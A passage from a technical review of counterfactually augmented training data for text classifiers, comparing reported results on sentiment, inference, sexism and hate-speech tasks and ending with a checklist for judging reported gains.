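| CAD, PairCFR | 66.8 | 89.9 |

PairCFR improves on plain CAD by about three points for inference and two for sentiment. Much of this gain doesn't require counterfactuals, since training on ordinary data with a contrastive loss comes within 0.9 points of PairCFR on inference and 0.6 on sentiment. The edits matter more for BERT on inference, where PairCFR reaches 55.6 per cent and the contrastive method without CAD reaches 52.4.

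Qiu and colleagues also varied the number of revisions per original. With T5, average accuracy on inference rose from 58.6 per cent with one revision to 64.5 per cent with four. The training set also grew, from 3,300 to 8,300 examples, but more data alone is unlikely to explain the gain, because training on 20,000 unedited examples gave only 61.2 per cent.

Fan and colleagues treat originals and revisions as two environments and use the method of Arjovsky and colleagues to penalise the model if its predictions are not well calibrated to both. A second penalty makes the representations of an original and its revision similar in the directions that don't affect the prediction. Together, the two penalties raised RoBERTa's average out-of-domain accuracy from 91.6 to 93.0 per cent on sentiment and from 71.0 to 72.7 per cent on inference. In tests by Qiu and colleagues, the method did 0.9 points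 better than plain CAD with RoBERTa on inference, but four points worse than plain CAD with SBERT, a smaller model.

### Making the edits more varied

*NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) lets a language model rewrite more of the sentence. It uses versions of GPT-2 trained only on positive or only on negative text. To make a negative sentence positive, the positive version generates a new sentence that must include the main nouns and noun phrases of the original, such as "film" or "source material". In the stricter variant, the new sentence also keeps the opening of the original, up to the point where the original stops being neutral.

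They trained RoBERTa on 8,173 original sentences and, except in the baseline, 2,203 revisions. Accuracy on text from other sources was as follows.

| Revisions | Twitter | Yelp | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.9 | 94.7 | 90.4 |
| Automatic replacement with antonyms | 77.6 | 94.2 | 91.0 |
| Looser rewrites, neutral opening kept | 78.7 | 94.8 | 91.9 |
| Human edits | 80.3 | 94.5 | 91.9 |

The looser rewrites did better than automatic antonyms and about as well as human edits, except on tweets. But when Howard and colleagues chose either the most or the least similar to the original of several rewrites, the more similar ones did better on tweets (77.7 against 77.0 per cent) and Amazon reviews (92.0 against 91.5). Removing the requirement to keep the original's nouns also lowered accuracy.

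In a manual check of 50 of the stricter rewrites, only about half had changed the sentiment. Many training labels were therefore probably wrong, which makes it hard to attribute the gain to better coverage of causal features. More fluent and varied sentences may have helped on their own.

Later methods check labels more carefully. *iFlip* (2026) reports that more reliable label changes tend to require more edits, so keeping edits as small as possible can reduce label quality. *Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) covers reviews that can praise one aspect, such as the food, and criticise another, such as the service. Replacing sentiment words from a list lowered ordinary test accuracy from 87.2 to 86.8 per cent, while edits checked for the intended aspect raised it to 88.4. On edited test pairs, the checked edits raised accuracy from 62.8 to 74.6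 per cent, but neither test measured accuracy in a new domain.

In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, Román Jaimes (2025) chooses edits to break particular correlations. In SNLI, all 1,784 second sentences containing "nobody is" are contradictions. A language model rewrites the first sentence but not the second, so that "nobody is" occurs equally often with another label. After fine-tuning on such pairs, a small network got both members of a test pair right 81.0 per cent of the time, up from 63.5. Its accuracy on ordinary SNLI fell from 89.4 to 84.1 per cent, but mixing in an equal number of randomly chosen original examples kept it at 88.4 without lowering accuracy on the pairs.

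Joshi and He also got better results by mixing in originals. A model trained on 7,000 examples, 10 per cent of them revisions made by insertion, matched or beat the unedited baseline on every type of edit. This agrees with the calculation that a small share of revisions works best when edits are incomplete, though having more originals also helps in itself.

### Auditing a CAD set

An audit needs a list of causal features that doesn't come from the edits. Someone who hasn't seen the revisions can read a few hundred unedited texts, preferably including some from the intended new domain, and note everything that supports each label. For film reviews, the list might include direct praise, comparisons with other films, sarcasm, star ratings and remarks about walking out. Auditors can then count how often editors changed each feature. In the SNLI set that Joshi and He sorted, phrase edits make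 up 40 per cent of the examples, quantity edits 5 per cent and negation edits 3 per cent. Grammatical types are easy to count but only a rough guide to causal features, because an inserted word can affect the meaning in many ways.

Giving the same texts to two editors provides a rough estimate of how much each edit covers. If J is the share of all edited places that both editors changed, and they chose independently among equally likely causal places, each editor changed 2J/(1 + J) of the causal places. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton found a 25 per cent overlap in film reviews in 2019, which would imply 40 per cent coverage. Actual coverage is lower if some places are more obvious than others, and higher if the editors made unnecessary changes. Coverage of 40 per cent is not a problem in itself if different edits cover different features, so it also helps to check whether the edits keep missing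 the same kinds of place.

A statistical test from Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, can find correlations that the editors introduced. With two labels, count the n times a word occurs in only one version of a pair, and let p be the share of those occurrences that go with one label. Then calculate

z = (p − 0.5) / √(0.25/n)

Words that occur in both versions cancel, so they can be left out. To test 10,000 words with at most a 1 per cent chance of any false alarm, z has to exceed about 4.75. A word that occurs 100 times is then suspect if at least 74 per cent of its occurrences go with one label, and a word that occurs 1,000 times if at least 57.5 per cent do.

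"Awful" will fail this test, as it should if the sentiment edits are good. Gardner and colleagues would still count it as an artifact, because they think no single word should predict the label in a test of language understanding. To find spurious features, someone has to read the list and separate words like "awful" from words like "minutes".

The labels need a separate check, since a wrong label can look like an incomplete edit. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) describes such a check for edited answers to questions. A second language model compares the original and edited answers in both orders, and the pair is kept only if both comparisons agree with the intended labels. For a small set, human readers can make the same comparison without being told which version is the original.

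Finally, one can hold out all edits of one kind, train on the others, and compare the model's accuracy on the held-out pairs with that of a model trained on the same number of unedited examples. If the model trained on CAD does worse, the remaining edits don't cover what the held-out kind changes, and a new domain may contain other features that no edit covers. At 70 per cent accuracy, a standard error of two points requires about 500 test examples. If the model trained on CAD does worse and new edits are too expensive, the cheapest remedy is to add unedited examples until the accuracy gap disappears.

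## Comparing the predictions with results across tasks and kinds of edit

A gain from balanced edits fits several explanations, so the most useful results come from cases where the noise account predicts no gain, or predicts that one kind of edit will work better than another.

### New domains that keep the spurious relation

If a model learns from book reviews that some genres tend to get bad verdicts, this will probably still hold for audiobooks, since the reviews cover the same titles. A model that misreads some of the praise then does better if it keeps using genre. In the worked example, balanced edits lower accuracy by 0.7 points where the relation is as strong as in training and raise accuracy by 1 point where it no longer holds.

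The other explanations predict that accuracy on audiobooks would rise instead. If a network neglects praise because genre is easier to learn, edits that force it to learn praise should also help with reviews that go against the genre, such as a favourable review of a horror novel. Accuracy would also rise if the edits helped only by adding new wording. One set of edited book reviews and two test sets, audiobooks and kitchen appliances, would be enough to check these predictions.

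The closest existing evidence is accuracy on ordinary IMDb reviews, where the relation is the same as in training. CAD lowered this accuracy slightly, as the noise account predicts. But a CAD set contains only half as many ordinary reviews as a baseline of equal size, which could also explain the drop.

### Edited pairs of sentences

Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, trained RoBERTa on three sets of sentence pairs: the CAD set for natural language inference, with about 8,300 pairs; an equal number of unedited pairs from SNLI, drawn five times; and the 1,700 originals that the editors had started from. They trained on each set 20 times with different settings and compared the median accuracy on MultiNLI. CAD did better than the 1,700 originals alone but no better than the equal number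 of unedited pairs.

The noise account predicts little gain here if MultiNLI shares SNLI's spurious relations. It probably shares many of them, since crowd workers used similar shortcuts in both datasets. The result is so far compatible with the account, but the incomplete edits that Joshi and He describe would explain it equally well.

Huang and colleagues suggest variety as a third explanation. They counted 21,500 different four-word sequences in the originals, 42,500 in the CAD set and 60,200 in the unedited set of the same size. CAD may therefore have improved on the originals because it contains more varied language. But if variety were all that mattered, CAD should have done worse than the unedited set, since it had 30 per cent fewer sequences. Either the edits made up for this or the difference in variety was too small to matter.

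The negation test is harder to reconcile with the noise account, because clean edits should not make a model rely more on a spurious word. Huang and colleagues used the same stress test as Joshi and He, in which the second sentence of every pair ends with "and false is not true". The model trained on CAD did worse than both the model trained on 8,300 unedited pairs and the one trained on the 1,700 originals.

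How workers made the edits may explain this. They revised each original four times, editing either the first or the second sentence to fit each of the other two labels. Editing the first sentence leaves the second one paired with all three labels, so its words no longer predict the label. Editing the second sentence produces new wording that occurs with only one label. Examples with an edited second sentence make up two fifths of the CAD set, and they may have strengthened the link between negation and contradiction that Joshi and He measured.

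Huang and colleagues see no obvious reason to pay for edits as training data under the usual crowdsourcing methods, assuming that an edit takes a worker about as long as a new example. They cite a similar result for reading comprehension by Khashabi, Khot and Sabharwal, who found CAD worthwhile only if edits were cheaper than new questions.

### Training on highlighted words

Edits add new text, so it's hard to separate the effect of removing spurious features from the effect of more varied wording. Highlighting avoids this problem. Katakkar, Yoo and colleagues (2021), in *Practical Benefits of Feature Feedback Under Distribution Shift*, used 1,200 film reviews in which people had marked the words that supported the label. In one of their methods, one network learns to pick out such words, and a second network classifies the review from those words alone. In the two-feature model, this amounts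 to leaving out the genre.

The table compares this method with ordinary training on the same reviews, using two pretrained networks, BERT and ELECTRA. The figures are average accuracies over five runs.

| Test data | BERT, all words | BERT, picked words | ELECTRA, all words | ELECTRA, picked words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 85.9 | 90.4 | 93.2 | 93.1 |
| Amazon | 78.1 | 92.3 | 72.8 | 84.2 |
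| Twitter | 70.6 | 68.6 | 67.5 | 66.7 |
| Yelp | 86.8 | 91.6 | 79.0 | 94.7 |

The gains on Amazon and Yelp are large, and new wording can't explain them. ELECTRA's results fit the noise account well, except on tweets. BERT's accuracy also rose by 4.5 points on film reviews, where the account predicts a small loss. The highlights probably also helped BERT recognise praise better, in which case some of its gain elsewhere comes from detecting the causal feature better.

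Tweets may be an exception because they contain only 31 per cent of the highlighted words, compared with 78 per cent for the Yelp reviews. A tweet will often contain none of the words that a model has learned to rely on. The low overlap doesn't explain everything, however, because Amazon reviews contain only 46 per cent of the highlighted words.

The same method did not help with natural language inference. On the matched half of MultiNLI, BERT's F1 score (which reflects both missed cases and false alarms) went from 69.7 to 69.8, and ELECTRA's fell from 86.5 to 77.1. Katakkar and colleagues point to how much of the vocabulary people highlighted at least once, which was 21 per cent for film reviews and 80 per cent for inference. The word "amazing" almost always indicates a positive review, but hardly any word indicates a contradiction regardless of what the other sentence says.

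The two-feature model assumes that one can separate the causal part of the text from the spurious part, which limits where it applies. In natural language inference, the causal feature is a relation between two sentences, and a word that is essential in one pair may be irrelevant in another.

The contrast between 21 and 80 per cent is probably exaggerated. The inference data came from the noise experiments of Kaushik and colleagues, who kept only pairs with at least ten highlighted words. With 6,318 pairs, a common word also has many chances to be highlighted at least once. The share of a word's occurrences that people highlighted would be a better measure.

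### Sexism and hate speech

In *How Does Counterfactually Augmented Data Impact Models for Social Computing Constructs?*, Sen, Samory and colleagues (2021) compared CAD with the same amount of unedited text on three tasks. The table gives BERT's macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two classes.

| Task | Original domain, unedited | Original domain, CAD | New domain, unedited | New domain, CAD |
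|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Sexism | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| Hate speech | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.66 |

The noise account predicts these losses in the original domain and gains in the new one. The weights of a logistic regression, a linear classifier, also moved in the expected direction. When trained on unedited text, the classifier gave large weights to "script" for sentiment and "football" for sexism. When trained with CAD, it put more of its largest weights on words from lists of emotional words, gendered words and slurs.

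But it is doubtful whether a gendered word is a causal feature of sexism. One edit changes "Females should not commentate on sport" to "AI should not commentate on sport". The words "should not commentate on sport" now occur with both labels, while "females" occurs only in the sexist version. A classifier could learn from such pairs that mentioning women makes a post sexist. Mentioning women is a spurious feature by the definition used for film reviews, because many posts about women are harmless and the harmless share varies between websites.

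The direction of the edits makes this worse, because the workers only turned sexist posts into harmless ones. Suppose 80 per cent of sexist posts and 50 per cent of harmless ones contain a gendered word, and half the training data is sexist. A post with a gendered word is then sexist 62 per cent of the time. If revisions replace half the harmless posts, and only a tenth of the revisions keep a gendered word, the figure rises to 73 per cent.

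Sen, Samory and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias*, tested this on two kinds of difficult text: real tweets that mention gender or another identity, and HateCheck, a set of short test cases that includes harmless uses of identity terms. The table shows the percentage of harmful posts that BERT caught and the percentage of harmless posts that it wrongly flagged.

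| Task and test | Caught, unedited | Caught, CAD | Wrongly flagged, unedited | Wrongly flagged, CAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexism, tweets | 36 | 67 | 16 | 37 |
| Sexism, HateCheck | 43 | 59 | 32 | 49 |
| Hate speech, tweets | 56 | 76 | 36 | 43 |
| Hate speech, HateCheck | 65 | 87 | 24 | 8 |

On the sexism cases in HateCheck, training on CAD raised the share of sexist posts caught and the share of harmless posts wrongly flagged by about the same amount. Macro F1 rose from 0.49 to 0.53 even though the model got no better at telling the two kinds of post apart. Part of a reported gain can therefore come from a change in how readily the model flags posts. On the tweets, the share caught rose by more than the share wrongly flagged, so the model did get somewhat better at telling sexist posts from harmless ones.

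Hate speech on HateCheck is the exception, as the model trained on CAD catches more hateful posts and raises fewer false alarms. Sen and colleagues (2022) found that the cases only this model got right include statements such as "I absolutely adore Muslims". They suggest that it learned to classify these correctly from edits to emotional words, which occur in 55 per cent of the hate speech revisions. Only 23 per cent of those revisions change an identity term, whereas 79 per cent of the sexism revisions change a gendered word.

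Results also varied with the type of edit used in training. On HateCheck, models trained only on edits to gendered or identity words produced the most false alarms for both tasks. Mixing in other edits, such as added negations, reduced false alarms for hate speech without lowering F1. Noise in the causal features doesn't predict this effect of edit type. The results fit better with the explanation that the edits were incomplete, since editors often left unchanged the context that makes an identity term harmless.

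### Automatic sentiment flipping

If balanced edits work by breaking the link between genre and verdict, a program that reverses the sentiment and keeps everything else should do as well as a person. Kaushik and colleagues tested four such programs. Hu and colleagues published the first in 2017, and programs by Li, Sudhakar and Madaan, each with colleagues, followed in 2018, 2019 and 2020. They paired the original film reviews with the programs' flipped versions and trained the same four classifiers they had used to compare CAD with the originals. The next table shows the average accuracy of the four classifiers.

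| Training data | Amazon | Twitter | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals and human edits | 78.2 | 70.1 | 83.1 |
| Originals only, same size | 74.4 | 62.5 | 80.1 |
| Originals and flips, Hu | 69.8 | 65.0 | 77.8 |
| Originals and flips, Li | 61.9 | 59.0 | 70.4 |
| Originals and flips, Sudhakar | 66.3 | 62.4 | 73.8 |
| Originals and flips, Madaan | 70.6 | 65.1 | 77.7 |

Kaushik and colleagues write that flipped reviews "often give better out-of-domain performance" than the same amount of original data, but their figures show this in only 8 of 48 comparisons. Six of the eight are on tweets, none is on Amazon reviews, and all involve the BiLSTM or BERT. Human edits did better than flipped reviews in all 48 comparisons.

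In the two-feature model, failed flips alone would not explain such large losses. Suppose half the flipped reviews keep their old sentiment but get the new label. With unlimited data and a reading error of variance 1, the weights become 0.35 on praise and −0.09 on genre. The classifier would still be right 72.7 per cent of the time where genre is uninformative, compared with 73.2 per cent for perfect edits and 72.2 per cent for originals alone. The wrong labels shrink the weight on praise but hardly change which reviews are classified as positive.

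With a few thousand reviews, a smaller weight on praise is harder to learn accurately, so failed flips can do more harm than this. The programs may also have changed other things. For example, a program that tends to insert the same stock phrases whenever it makes a review positive creates a new spurious feature. The comparison therefore shows that human edits have something these flips lack, but not whether it is correct labels, unchanged context or natural wording.

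### Edits written by language models

Language models write more fluent edits than the earlier programs but often leave the true label unchanged. Sen, Assenmacher and colleagues (2023), in *People Make Better Edits*, compared human edits with edits by ChatGPT, by Flan-T5 (a smaller instruction-following model) and by Polyjuice, a version of GPT-2 trained to produce counterfactuals. They trained RoBERTa on the same amount of data in each case. On text from new sources, human edits gave the best results for hate speech, followed by ChatGPT's. A mixture of human and automatic edits was best for sexism. Edits by Flan-T5 and Polyjuice did poorly.

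For example, given "I do not like female engineering teachers", Polyjuice replaced "engineering" with "managers", which leaves the sentence as sexist as before, while ChatGPT wrote that the speaker has no preference for female or male engineering teachers. Sen and colleagues assumed that every edit had reversed the label, but Polyjuice's developers report that 40 to 63 per cent of its edits do not, depending on the task. The ranking of the methods therefore partly reflects how many wrong labels each one produced.

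Two studies from 2026 extend the question to other languages. In *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) had three language models edit text in six languages, then trained a multilingual BERT on the originals and the edits. For natural language inference, accuracy on English rose by 1.2 to 2.4 points, depending on which model wrote the edits, but accuracy on Swahili fell by 1.3 to 3.8 points. For topic classification, only English and Spanish improved reliably.

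Wang and colleagues attribute the weak results to faulty edits. Many edits changed a classifier's prediction without changing the text's topic, so they entered the training data with the wrong label. When they removed edits that were in the wrong language or merely copied the original, overall performance improved. Augmentation also doubled the size of the training set, so even the gains may come from the extra text.

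*Macro* concludes that augmentation helps only when the counterfactuals are good enough. Its method trains a language model, Gemma3-12B, to prefer small edits that change the model's own answer. Adding these edits to the original training data raised average accuracy across seven languages by 0.6 points on one topic dataset and 0.4 on another. Adding edits from plain prompting instead lowered it by 0.7 and 1.7 points, respectively.

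The conclusion is plausible, but these differences are small. The percentages come from test sets of 204 and 111 sentences per language, so the gains amount to nine more correct answers out of 1,428 and three more out of 777. The test sentences also came from the original domain, where the noise account predicts a slight loss from good edits. The gains are therefore more likely to come from additional data than from removing a spurious feature.

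### Images and an informed teacher

Image experiments make it easier to control which feature is spurious. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, use a generative model to alter an image until a trained classifier changes its answer. A teacher then judges whether the relevant feature has changed. If it has, the altered image gets the new label. If only something irrelevant has changed, the image keeps its old label and becomes a training example that counters the classifier's shortcut.

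The teacher can be a person, a second classifier trained without the spurious correlation, or a program given the locations of the relevant pixels. On synthetic images of a square against a background, all three improved the classifier. A fourth teacher that accepted or rejected images at random reduced the classifier's accuracy to chance. Bender and colleagues infer that the benefit comes from the information the teacher provides, not from the extra images.

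The random teacher is a poor control for the effect of adding images, however, because it also adds wrong labels. Its results show that wrong labels can outweigh the benefit of the altered images. An ordinary augmentation method, which varies the images without targeting the classifier's mistakes, is a better comparison. With 1,000 images and a strong spurious correlation, that method raised average accuracy across the combinations of class and spurious feature from 51.1 to 54.9 per cent, while the informed method raised it to 94.5 per cent.

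Bender and colleagues say the classifier uses the background because it correlates with the square's brightness and covers more pixels. They don't suggest that the square is hard to see. Their account resembles the explanations based on small weights, in which a model relies more on a feature that varies on a larger scale, even when it receives the causal feature without noise.

Their method still improved accuracy on these images when they removed the spurious correlation completely. They infer that the teacher also corrects other, unknown mistakes. Human editors may do the same, since their revisions contain much information about how language expresses a verdict.

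### Tests on current language models

The classifiers in most of these experiments are far smaller than current language models, and many people now ask a large model for a label instead of training a classifier. In the 2023 experiments on harmful language, ChatGPT, given only a few examples, often did better than the trained RoBERTa models, though its training data may have included some of the older test sets.

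Recent work covers parts of the question. *CoBA* (2025) uses GPT-4o-mini to write counterfactuals but trains smaller classifiers such as BERT and T5 on them. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) adds spurious features to the data used to fine-tune language models, for instance by making correct answers more likely to contain a date. It varies the share of examples with these features between 10 and 90 per cent, but it does not vary how clearly the model can detect what makes an answer correct.

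*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) does vary noise. Wrong labels did the most damage, while spelling and grammatical errors occasionally improved results slightly. But the paper doesn't separate errors that affect causal words from those that affect spurious ones, so the results can't show whether weight moves between the two. *COFFEQA* (2026) notes that fine-tuning large language models on counterfactual data has received limited attention.

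No published study appears to have varied the noise in causal features for a current language model and compared how much edits help at each level, so it is an open question whether the noise account applies to these models. If the models recognise praise almost perfectly, the account predicts that edits will help little in a sentiment task. Edits could still help in tasks where the relevant feature is hard to detect.

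### A checklist for reported gains

1. **Baseline.** Check that the comparison uses the same number of unedited texts. If the edits cost more than new examples, the budget should be equal too. A further baseline in which people reword the originals without changing the label would show how much new wording contributes.

2. **Coverage.** Find out which features the editors changed, and test the model on texts where one of those features is present but the context reverses its meaning. For hate speech, this could be praise for a minority or a quotation from an abusive message. A model that fails on them has probably learned to react to the edited words alone.

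3. **Side effects.** Have someone label a sample of revisions without seeing the intended labels, and check whether the editors worked in both directions. When a model has to detect something harmful, compare false alarms at a setting where both models catch the same share of harmful texts.

4. **The spurious relation.** List words that the editors left alone and that the model trained on originals relies on. Then measure whether they still go with the same label in the new domain. If they do and accuracy rises anyway, the gain has some other source. If they no longer do and accuracy stays the same, the edits may be incomplete, or the model may have relied on those words too little for their removal to matter.
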